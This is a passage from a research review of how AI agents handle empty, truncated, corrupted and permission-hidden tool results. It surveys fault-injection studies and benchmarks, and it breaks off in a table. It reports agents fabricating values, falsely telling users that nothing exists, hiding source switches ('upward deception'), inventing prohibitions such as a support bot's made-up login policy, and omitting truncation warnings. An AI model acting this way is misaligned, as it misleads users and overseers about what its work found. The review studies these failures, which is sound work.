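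The method needs several precautions. Li and colleagues started with 135 parameters and excluded 42 because even a valid value did not change the results. Some services may always ignore those parameters, so the exclusion could hide some silent failures. They excluded another 22 because the service rejected the value they had believed to be valid. They also repeated every rejected request, because one service returned the code 400, which normally means that the request itself is bad, to callers who sent requests too quickly. An agent that received that reply would probably rewrite a good query when it only needed to wait.

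This left 219 altered values for 71 parameters, from 27 vendors. Li and colleagues set aside the values that the services interpreted correctly. Where a program could check the constraint, all 111 of the remaining cases produced an honest error. Where the constraint appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. (An appendix gives 64 silent failures out of 82, apparently because it includes unstable services that the main count leaves out. It also shows none where a program could check the constraint.)

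The 111 out of 111 is less surprising because Li and colleagues reached every vendor through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through one connection. Monid's software checks each query against the schema before passing it on. It produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those queries never reached the vendors. The result shows that a program with a list of permitted values will enforce the list, but it doesn't show that vendors with better schemas run servers that report invalid queries more reliably.

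The authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. Evidence that a checking layer prevents silent failures makes Monid's kind of product look useful, although the authors argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors rather than favourable to Monid. The figures from live services depend on Monid, but the audit of public API descriptions does not. The live figures also cover only cheap, read-only services, so the result of 44 out of 61 may not hold for APIs in general.

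The error messages in the probe also differed greatly in detail. Each of Monid's rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the accepted values, while the vendors' own 14 rejections contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400". An agent can use Monid's message to correct its query, but with the vendors' message it has to guess what was wrong.

### How the silent failures affected agents

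Li and colleagues next gave twelve models access to live services and requests in ordinary English, such as finding people who work in human resources at US companies. The people-search service accepts eighteen terms for a department, but its description gives only one, `executive`, as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service did not recognise. They might send `human_resources` when the accepted term was `hr`.

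The models did much better with two other filters whose descriptions listed the permitted terms, failing in 9 of 178 attempts. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, they correctly sent `valid` all 23 times. The models could evidently use unfamiliar terms once they had seen them.

To find out what the agents would tell users, Li and colleagues let them read the replies and retry before answering. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with no results, even though the true answers were in the millions. In 41% of these runs, the agent said that no such people existed, and in 28% it said so without qualification. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of the runs, the agent invented a figure.

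Li and colleagues report that agents detected the failure in 11 of 94 runs (12%) and repaired it in none. They counted a failure as detected if the agent tried a different value. The retries failed because the agents were guessing synonyms. Agents looking for information security staff tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the accepted term was `it`. One agent removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 results.

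The 12% probably understates how often agents suspected a problem. Most answers contained some hedge, and in at least one the agent told the user that the filter might need a different value, although it had not tried one. That answer is much better than a flat denial that engineers exist, but it leaves the problem to the user, who knows less about the query than the agent does.

The remedy was to list the permitted terms in the schema. With the department terms listed there, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89, with no change to the models. The model can choose from the list, and a program can reject any value outside it. That check is still useful, since 3 of 395 calls used a value that was not on the list.

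Two other vendors' services produced no silent empty results in the agent tests. One of them used standard language codes such as `en`, which every model could already supply. The other, a car-listing service, described its condition filter as "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts, although the service also accepted `cpo`. The results were plausible but did not answer the request. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, and their three-call probe cannot detect it because `used` is a valid value. Listing all the terms in the schema fixed this too.

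### Losses between the database and the agent

Even a correct query can come back without the information that would explain the result. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. An agent in ToolUniverse calls a wrapper, a small program that presents a database as a tool. The wrapper calls the database's API, and the API queries the database. They looked for failures in seven places:

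- The database lacks the information or labels it ambiguously.
- The API lacks a function that the database's website has.
- The API has the function but omits some of its fields or options.
- No wrapper gives access to a function that the API has.
- A wrapper gives access to the function but omits some fields or options.
- The agent cannot use the output, perhaps because it is too long.
- The agent misinterprets the output.

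A manual review confirmed 91 failures in 15 tools. The API caused 52 of them and the wrapper caused 25. The most common type was missing data or fields, with 38 cases.

One case came from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. The website marks a trial "No Results Posted" if nobody has posted results for it. The agent instead received a success status and an empty field for outcomes, which could also mean that the wrapper had failed to fetch the results. In the logic notation of the previous section, the website establishes `−results_posted`, while the empty field supports only `not results_posted`. The register knew the reason for the gap, and the software in between removed it. (Singh and colleagues count this as an API failure but describe the wrapper as omitting the notice, so the split between 52 and 25 is probably approximate.)

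Another search of the same register returned nothing because the agent used the wrong search term. Singh and colleagues had asked for studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations", which are breaches of a US law on reporting trial results. The agent searched for the whole phrase, but the register's search term was just "FDAAA 801".

Singh and colleagues found failures in 91 of the 198 hand-checked tests. This 46% is the share of suspected failures that they could confirm. They had a model compare each tool's documentation, website, code and bug reports to find likely failures, and then wrote queries to trigger them. They also chose the 15 tools because the search had turned up candidates worth investigating. Ordinary queries might run into these failures far less often. The small number of misinterpretations by the agent doesn't show how often agents misread tools either, because most of the tests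 targeted the tools. Singh and colleagues say the proportions are not representative.

### Truncation and pagination

Software often shortens a long result before the agent reads it. An API may return only the first page of results until the caller requests more, or it may cap the total number. Singh and colleagues found that a search of EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data with more than 61,000 entries, returned at most 1,000 rows. An entry missing from a broad search may therefore just be beyond the limit. Their agent also misjudged whether paginated results from the EU's clinical trials register were complete. It generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a failed authorisation, but often didn't mention possible truncation.

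To get the next page, a caller usually sends back a cursor, a marker that the server supplied with the previous page. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for services that help agents find tools and one another, requires the server to return an error if the cursor is invalid or has expired. If the server returned the first page again instead, the agent could believe it had read everything.

The orchestration code around the model, or harness, can also truncate results. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied a harness for an agent that diagnoses computer faults from detailed records of system activity. Over 720 runs, the harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, each time leaving broken JSON, the bracketed format of the replies quoted in this report. The model had plenty of room for the missing text, since the longest prompt took up only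 5.75% of what it could read at once.

The harness kept roughly the first 6,000 characters of each result, and the tool always wrote its fields in the same order, so the same fields were always at risk of being cut. Among the cut results, one list of running programs reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while a later list in the same results reached it in only 4.7%. In one recording from a real deployment, the later list held 128 records, including the evidence of the fault, and the model received none of them.

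The agent diagnosed 0 to 24 out of 60 faults when the evidence was in the later list, compared with 40 to 55 out of 60 when it came early. To test whether the cuts were to blame, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then put the defect back. The agent still named the right program in 15 of 15 runs with the defect, compared with 14 of 15 without it, because the faulty program was the busiest one in the recording and could be identified by other means. But it needed a median of 68 tool calls with the defect, up from 53 without it.

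The real deployment offered no such alternative, and the agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and 0 of 5 with the defect. These numbers are small, and Sehgal and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the cuts caused the overall drop in accuracy. Their experiment suggests that measuring only final answers can miss the damage, because an agent may make up for lost evidence with extra work.

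Broken JSON at least gives the model a clue that something is missing. A harness that closed the brackets after cutting the text would remove that clue. Sehgal and colleagues also examined seven frameworks for building agents and found two that cut tool output by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. A component in another framework cuts at whole lines and adds a notice.

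Such notices seem useful. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool outputs read by coding agents and found truncation notices in 518. Agents narrowed the search in their next action after 76.9% of the notices that included advice, such as how to narrow it, and after 44.0% of those without advice. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and they may have appeared in different situations from the others, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

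Information can even get lost between parts of the same agent. In the system that Sehgal and colleagues studied, the agent divided its investigation among workers and could use only the findings they handed over. In one set of 554 workers, 98 handed over nothing. The final stage could not tell whether a worker had found nothing or had failed to pass on what it found.

### Denials that look like empty results

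HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, uses the code 401 for a missing or invalid login and 403 for a refused request. But the HTTP specification also allows a server to send 404, "Not Found", both when it can't find a record and when it is hiding the existence of a forbidden one. An agent that receives a 404 therefore can't conclude that the record is absent, even if all the software involved follows the standard.

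Guides for developers describe the same choice. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a page in a widely used reference on web technology, notes that a server's owner may prefer to return 404 rather than acknowledge that something exists. Queensland Government's *RMS 4.3 A resource is restricted* prescribes 403 for a restricted page that "the user is allowed to know" about.

Search tools and databases can also hide a denial by leaving out the records that an account isn't allowed to read. If a customer has three open complaints and the agent is allowed to read only two, it receives a list of two. This is harder to notice than an empty list because nothing appears to be missing. An agent asked whether any complaint involves an injury could read both, find no injury and answer no, when the third complaint does involve one.

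*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests this situation with 72 tasks about company acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task has six invented documents, and in 58 of the tasks the agent is not allowed to read one that matters. In one task, the agent must recommend whether to go ahead with an acquisition. The documents it can read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. One readable document states that it excludes restricted internal material, so a careful agent has grounds to say that its evidence is incomplete.

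Tallam's main measure is the share of incomplete tasks in which a system gives an answer that looks complete and fails to report the gap correctly. A simple program that answered from the readable documents and never mentioned a gap did this in 100% of the incomplete tasks. A program that reported every gap, and withheld its answer where the rules required it, did this in none. Both results follow from how Tallam wrote the programs, so they confirm that the scoring works but are not evidence about how language models behave.

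Tallam also ran preliminary tests on five older models. On the acquisition tasks, Claude Haiku gave complete-looking answers in 28.6% of the incomplete cases and GPT-4o did so in 4.8%. Two larger Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B never did. None of the five did so on the compliance tasks. On the security tasks, Haiku made the opposite mistake and withheld an answer in 21.4% of the cases where the rules allowed a partial one. These results suggest that models often act on a stated limit to their evidence, but not that they could detect a limit their documents don't mention.

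### What a denial can give away

Hiding a denial causes problems for the agent and its user, but announcing one can also do harm. Suppose an employee wants to know whether a particular customer has complained about them. If the tool returns a 403 error when there is a confidential complaint and an empty list when there is none, the employee can find out by asking the agent to look, even though the tool never shows the complaint's text.

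The leak comes from the difference between the two replies. If the agent's role may not read any complaints, the tool can send the same 403 for every customer, whether or not that customer has complained. That reply gives the agent an accurate explanation without revealing anything about an individual. A general rule about a role is therefore usually safe to announce, unless the rule itself is secret. A rule that hides only some complaints is harder to handle.

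Here are four ways a tool could reply about a customer whose only complaint is confidential.

| Reply | What the employee could learn about this customer | What the agent can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| An empty list, with no notice | Nothing | The search returned no complaints |
| An empty list, with a notice on every reply that results cover only complaints this account may read | Nothing | It found no complaints that it may read, but others may exist |
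| 403, sent only when there is a hidden complaint | A complaint exists | The system refused access to a complaint |
| 403, with the name of the restricted file | A complaint exists, and perhaps what it is about | Which file is missing and whom to ask for it |

The standing notice in the second row seems to be the best compromise for rules that hide individual records. It reveals nothing about the customer, because the tool sends it even when there is nothing to hide. The agent also learns from it whether the tool hides its denials, which mattered most in the previous section's probability calculations. But the agent has to qualify every empty result, including the many genuine ones, and users may learn to ignore the warning. Users also can't tell whether asking for wider access is worthwhile.

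Tallam favours more detail and scores an agent partly on whether it names the missing requirement and the restricted area that holds it. This would help a manager find the right person to ask. But in the acquisition example, a report that names a missing liability annex reveals that the annex exists, which could affect the negotiations. The benchmark doesn't penalise this, so a high score doesn't show that an agent's report would be safe to give to everyone who might read it.

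Xu's design is meant to protect both interests. A public reply must not reveal a restricted record through its error codes, number of results or response time. But a server whose whole index has failed must return an error rather than an empty list. The two rules are compatible because secrecy can justify disguising a denial as an empty result, but not a general outage, which affects every query and so reveals nothing about a particular record.

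Xu also allows a separate, controlled interface to record why the system filtered out a result, so that authorised administrators can look it up. The complaints agent could then tell the user that it found no complaints it was allowed to read and that an administrator could check for others. This answer would be true whether or not a confidential complaint existed, so the agent would not need to know.

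## What agents do with missing, partial and corrupted results

Researchers need to know what a correct reply would have contained to judge how an agent handles a bad one. Most experiments therefore use fault injection, in which a program between the agent and its tools spoils chosen replies in a known way. The researchers can then compare what the agent tells the user with the correct reply.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, each with the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models scored up to 47% below their best results without a calculator, because they tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. When asked only whether the output was right, the models often rejected it, and the larger ones did so even on problems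 they could not solve. They detected the error less reliably when they also had to produce an answer. All five models, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, are now old, and later experiments have used newer models and a wider range of faults.

### Error messages and unusable values

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested the case where the tool never supplies the answer. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional systems, such as a bank's accounts and a warehouse's stock. Each question asks for one exact value, such as an account balance, that the agent can get only from a tool. The agent must call the tool at least once and may call it again, but it always gets the same useless reply, so the right response is always to say that it could not get the value.

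Sethi and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups. In an honest failure report, the agent blames the tool's reply. In a fabrication, it states a value that the reply does not support. In a hedged answer, it gives a value with a warning. In a false prohibition, it blames a permission or limit that the tool's description contradicts. They added fabrications and false prohibitions to get a misreporting rate. They left out 336 questions that asked for something outside the tool's described purpose, because an agent could truthfully say that the tool did not provide it.

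The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other 688 questions, with 86 for each type of failure. The prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| Failure | What the tool returned | Misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | `"status": "error"` and an error code | 0.0% |
| Timeout | `"status": "error"` after the time limit | 0.0% |
| Truncated | `"status": "ok"`, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
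| Empty | `"status": "ok"`, with no data | 8.1% |
| Wrong fields | `"status": "ok"`, without the field needed | 14.0% |
| Stale | `"status": "ok"`, with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Corrupted | `"status": "ok"`, with content such as `#Zx!!` | 23.3% |
| Redacted | `"status": "ok"`, with `[REDACTED]` as the value | 45.3% |

Under this prompt, the model misreported none of the 172 signalled failures. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, still far below the 18.8% average for the six silent types. Almost all the misreports were fabrications, and only one of the 688 answers was a false prohibition.

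Among the silent failures, the model did worst when something else appeared where the value should have been. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication if it repeats an unusable payload without a warning, so "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts the same as "The balance is $4,182.30". The first answer is poor, but the user can see that it contains no balance, whereas the second could lead them to spend money they don't have. The 45.3% figure for redacted values combines both kinds of answer, so it is not the rate at which the model invented balances. The models very rarely warned about a value they passed on, with one hedged answer in 5,111 responses.

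The prompt also affected misreporting. Removing the instruction to rely on the tool's value reduced misreporting by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 14.1% to 10.2%, and three other models fabricated less by 6 to 17 percentage points. Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. Misreporting was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the most forceful wording about giving a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler test in which the agent could not call the tool again, so the three figures are not strictly comparable. They read the prompts of nine frameworks in all and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

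A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers. Its labels agreed with a person's on 94.4% of the relevant answers in a 30-answer check. The check was small, but a few wrong labels would not explain a gap between 0.0% and 18.8%.

Agents can often do something other than answer or admit failure, and an error message may not be enough to keep them honest. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and mismatched sources of information. The 11 models tested typically guessed results, ran unsupported simulations or switched to another source, and did not report doing so. The paper calls this deception, though a model that didn't recognize that the change of source mattered would behave the same way.

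Some agents act on information they never received. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes an experiment in simulated airline customer service, where the lookup an agent needs before changing a record fails. Agents that tried to recover could complete the task and still make changes unsupported by any successful lookup or authorised statement from the user. A test that checked only whether the agent had completed the task would count these runs as successes.

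### Truncated data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks, each with a planned alternative route to the answer in case the main one failed. The tools worked on real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers injected nine types of fault and ran 2,100 tests in total.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the truth and graded it as correct, a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure (no result given). Overall, 45.6% of the runs ended in a correct answer, 17.3% in a fabrication and 37.1% in an honest failure. The last column below is the share of unsuccessful runs that ended in a fabrication, calculated from the other columns.

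| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Fabrications among unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Script error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
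| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Truncated data produced by far the most fabrications. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

It is debatable whether this answer was a fabrication, because the agent added the rows correctly and the tool's reply contained no error indicating that half of them were missing. The 38.3% is therefore better understood as the rate of confident wrong answers than as the rate of fabrication. It probably understates the danger of incomplete data, because the truncation fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, as could happen when the tool returned only one row.

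Permission errors led to an honest failure, in which the agent said it had no result, in 78.1% of runs. This is partly because the agents rarely found another way to the answer, and the test stopped them from changing the permissions themselves. They still fabricated results in 15.3% of runs, slightly more often than after a timeout.

Kaynar and colleagues argue that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. This is true in their data, though the type of fault accounts for only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. Most of the rest presumably comes from differences between tasks and from chance.

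### Changing only the payload

The nine faults differ in more than what the agent reads. They also affect different tools, for example, and some go away on a second attempt. To isolate the effect of what the agent reads, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that and kept the tool, the point of failure and the persistence of the fault the same. They ran each of the four agents three times on every version of 27 of the tasks.

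| Payload | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The denial cut fabrication by more than half compared with partial data. The rate of honest failure hardly changed, so the main benefit was more correct answers. Agents that learned the data was unavailable had a reason to look for the alternative route, unlike agents that had received some plausible rows. Without an alternative, as in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the same agents could at best have reported the failure.

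The effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, fabricated in 37% and 33%. It answered correctly in only 18.9% of runs in the main experiment, so many of its wrong answers probably had little to do with the payload.

### Retries and acceptance on first contact

In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, fabrication was most common among agents that had hardly retried. When the fault was persistent, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once ended in a fabrication in 20.7% of runs, compared with 11.9% for agents that retried twice and 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. In that last group, 82.2% of runs ended in an honest failure.

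Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it receives them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. An agent that receives an error is more likely to retry, and if the retries fail, the errors show that the result is missing.

This doesn't mean that retrying makes an agent less likely to fabricate. The retry figures count only calls that visibly failed, and a truncated reply looks like a success. Runs with truncated data, which contain many fabrications, therefore tend to fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. For permission and login errors, which an agent can hardly mistake for data, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

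The direct evidence that agents accept a damaged result when they first see it comes from the runs with truncated or malformed data. In 554 of the 609 runs with such a fault, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of these 554 runs ended in a fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating it helped. Repeating the call could not have repaired the data in these tests, because the tool damaged the reply in the same way every time, as with the misread complaints query.

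### Plausible wrong values

An agent may be more likely to catch a wrong value if it conflicts with something else in the task, such as a fuel reading that exceeds the tank's capacity. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested agents on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a share-trading service. Each faulty trial had one fault, and later calls worked normally. Three types of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) came with an error message. The fourth silently changed the result by moving a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field.

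Six models completed 1,920 trials. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of them, leaving out those in which the fault never took effect. A judging model was given the tool call, the reply and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there was a fault. It labelled whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. Its labels matched a person's in 85.9% of the trials that both had labelled.

Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials. The rates for the three kinds of error were within a point of one another, although the errors need different responses. Agents treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in only 58.8% of trials, and even this may overstate how many corrupted values they caught, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded without a fault. If they made such unrelated reports equally often in the corrupted trials, they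 noticed the corruption itself about 44% of the time.

Kraishan also checked whether agents recovered, by comparing the final state of the environment with its state after a run without faults. The baseline is 63.3%, which is how often two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state. A missing tool reduced the figure to 39.9%, but silent corruption left it at 60.4%, which is within normal variation. Corruption looks almost harmless here because the measure covers only the records an agent changes, not what it tells the user. For example, an agent that reports a corrupted fuel level misleads the user but leaves the car's state unchanged.

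### Whether reasoning helps

Kraishan paired each of three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they respond, with an ordinary model from the same family. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models treated the reply as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. There was no clear difference in how often they recovered.

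The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen3. It was much smaller and statistically uncertain for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. The measure could also undercount what reasoning models notice, because an agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it is counted as having missed it. If reasoning models do more of their noticing before they write a message, they would appear to notice less and change course more, as they did here.

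When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their four agents from writing out any reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% of runs with truncated data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Writing out some reasoning therefore seems to help a given model catch bad data, but this doesn't show that a model trained to reason for longer will be more careful than its ordinary counterpart.

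### Recovering without noticing

An agent can accept a wrong result and still reach the right answer if later evidence corrects it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* examines this with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The paper takes successful runs, replaces one tool output that the answer depended on, and lets the agent continue with working tools.

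Across 3,175 of these altered runs, with three models and six kinds of replacement, the agent still gave the right answer in 87.5% of the runs judged, including 54.8% in which it didn't acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually failed to notice wrong evidence that read fluently. The choice of model mattered most, with GPT-4.1 recovering 94% to 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71% to 78%.

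Unlike the complaints agent, these agents could run further searches that worked, and they may have already known some of the answers, since the questions are about public facts. A customer's complaints are in one private database, so an agent that accepts a wrong list will probably never see anything that corrects it. Even when an agent recovers from bad data and answers correctly, the people who run the tool do not learn about the fault if the agent doesn't report it.

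Having its own evidence gives an agent some protection against wrong tool results. *ToolGate* (2026) examines agents that can see an image and also call tools to analyse it. In 309 cases, the agent would have answered correctly before the call, but the tool returned a wrong result. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). False reports of absence could be more persuasive. When a tool wrongly reported that a plainly visible object was missing from the image, the confidence of an agent that had not been warned to be sceptical fell sharply.

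### Ignoring a correct result

Trusting a tool's result too little is also a mistake. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks that require a tool whose reply differs from what a model probably remembers, and the model should use the reply. Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 ignored the reply in 0.7% to 5.5% of these tasks, Llama 3.1 70B in 11.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.4%. A more common mistake was failing to make a valid tool call, which happened in 11.8% to 28.5% of the tasks, depending on the model.

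How often models ignored results also varied by subject. By a stricter, rule-based count that excluded the two Llama models, Soni found that the median model ignored 12.2% of the results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. The finance tasks involved share prices and similar figures, for which a model is likely to have a plausible old value in memory.

*ToolFailBench* penalises a model for rejecting a surprising result, while the broken-calculator experiment penalises it for accepting one. The right response depends on whether the model has a better source than the tool. It can check a multiplication itself, but it can't work out today's share price or a customer's current complaints. A model that trusted all its tools less would probably accept fewer wrong calculations but reject more correct information that it couldn't work out itself.

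### Searches that stop early

Sometimes every tool works and results are missing because the agent did not look in enough places. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every relevant document in a large collection, such as every medical paper that reports a particular reaction to a drug. The ten collections contain about 4,700 to 291,000 documents each, and about 5% are relevant. Unlike most of the fault-injection experiments, this study used recent, powerful models: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

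GPT-6.1 Sol found 62.8% of the relevant documents, GPT-6 Astra 69.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 81.9% in 100 searches each, with half of a collection available in every search. The agents were evidently much better at recognising relevant documents than at finding them. When Zhang and colleagues gave them only 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, all three scored 93% to 94% on a combined measure of how many relevant documents an agent finds and how many of its choices are right. None scored above 64.4% on the same measure in the full searches.

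The Codex agents usually read a small sample, wrote rules to pick out relevant documents and ran the rules over the rest. In one search of 290,956 documents, 98.9% never appeared in any text GPT-6.1 Sol read. The rules missed a lot. For example, when GPT-6 Astra had to find false claims, it filtered claims by how many words they shared with the evidence. The rule passed over a false claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

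Even so, in 184 of their 200 runs, the Codex agents did not acknowledge in the final message that their search had not been exhaustive. Claude Opus 5.5 had read far more, usually by dividing the documents among many smaller agents, yet in 72 of 100 runs it said that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned a more limited reservation.

A user who asked for every relevant document may well take the lack of a warning as a claim that the agent found everything, though the two are not quite the same. The Claude and GPT models ran in different software, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the software around it explains the difference in disclosure.

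The Codex agents missed a larger share of the relevant documents when the collections were larger. When they searched a tenth of each collection, GPT-6.1 Sol found 80% of the relevant documents and GPT-6 Astra found 84.3%. With the full collections, these figures fell to 48.4% and 53.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped only from 84.2% to 81.2%, but its more thorough search cost about $317, compared with $36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A simple program that had a cheaper model read every document found 80.8% of the relevant ones for $29, although more of the documents it returned were irrelevant.

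### Why the rates differ

All three experiments that compared error messages with faulty replies found that agents do worse when a faulty reply looks like a success. The rates they report differ widely, largely because they count different things.

| Experiment | What counts as a bad outcome | After an error message | After a faulty reply marked as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | An unsupported value, a repeated placeholder or a false reason | 0.0% | 3.5% to 45.3% |
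| Kraishan | No sign that the agent saw a problem | 8.7% | 41.2% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | A wrong or unsupported final answer | 6.1% to 15.3% | 16.4% if malformed, 38.3% if truncated |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | A wrong final answer | Not compared | 12.5% |

Timeouts led to no misreporting in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, but they led to fabrication in 14.7% of runs in the one by Kaynar and colleagues. In the first experiment, the agent needed a single value and had no other way to get it. The second involved several steps and an alternative route, so the agent had more ways to go wrong after the timeout. Its grading also counted any wrong answer as fabrication, even one the agent would have given without a fault. Half of its runs used Llama 3.1 models from 2024.

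Truncation reverses the order. The misreporting rate was 3.5% in the first experiment, and the fabrication rate was 38.3% in the second. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply before the value, so the agent could see that it had nothing to report, whereas Kaynar and colleagues left enough rows for the agent to calculate a total.

Results for empty replies vary for a similar reason. Sethi and colleagues found 8.1% misreporting in tests that asked for things that must exist, such as an account's balance. Li and colleagues tested people searches, where zero was a possible answer, and agents wrongly said that nobody matched in 41% of the runs that ended with no results. The complaints query is closer to the people search, since many customers have no complaints.

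### What is known of current models

None of these fault-injection experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Sethi and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Kraishan's models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest overall fabrication rate, at 5.5%, compared with 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with truncated data. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 62.9% of runs, close to DeepSeek-V4's 67.6%, but it fabricated in 19.0%. Better models seem to fabricate less overall, but two models of similar ability can differ widely.

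Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in automated tests the model was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

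*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that when a prompt called for a tool the model did not have, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models had often made up both the tool call and its output. A missing tool is easier to detect than missing data, because a model can compare the request with its list of tools. Half a sales table may look complete to any model unless something else in the task reveals the gap.

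## When agents report a prohibition that does not exist

In April 2025, the coding assistant Cursor kept logging out people who used it on more than one device. Some wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI support bot, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The cause appears to have been a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

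The bot's answer was a false prohibition because it presented a fault as a rule. The news reports don't show whether the bot had called a tool that failed or guessed. Researchers have to break tools on purpose to find out whether failed tool calls lead agents to invent rules.

### Singh's experiment

In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Aarushi Singh (2026) built 12 mock business tools, including ones that look up medical records, contracts, account balances and stock levels. Each had a one-sentence description that mentioned no privacy rule or permission. Singh wrote 30 routine requests for these tools, such as checking the status of a support ticket. Every call returned status 200 and one of four useless payloads: an empty list, a null value, an unexplained code (`errorcode_x74`), or a record that contained only an ID. Singh ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B)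 on every combination of request and payload, for a total of 480 runs.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sorted the final answers into three classes. Singh calls the third an "unfaithful safety refusal".

| Class | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure report | Pull up a user's profile | The agent "was unable to retrieve the profile" |
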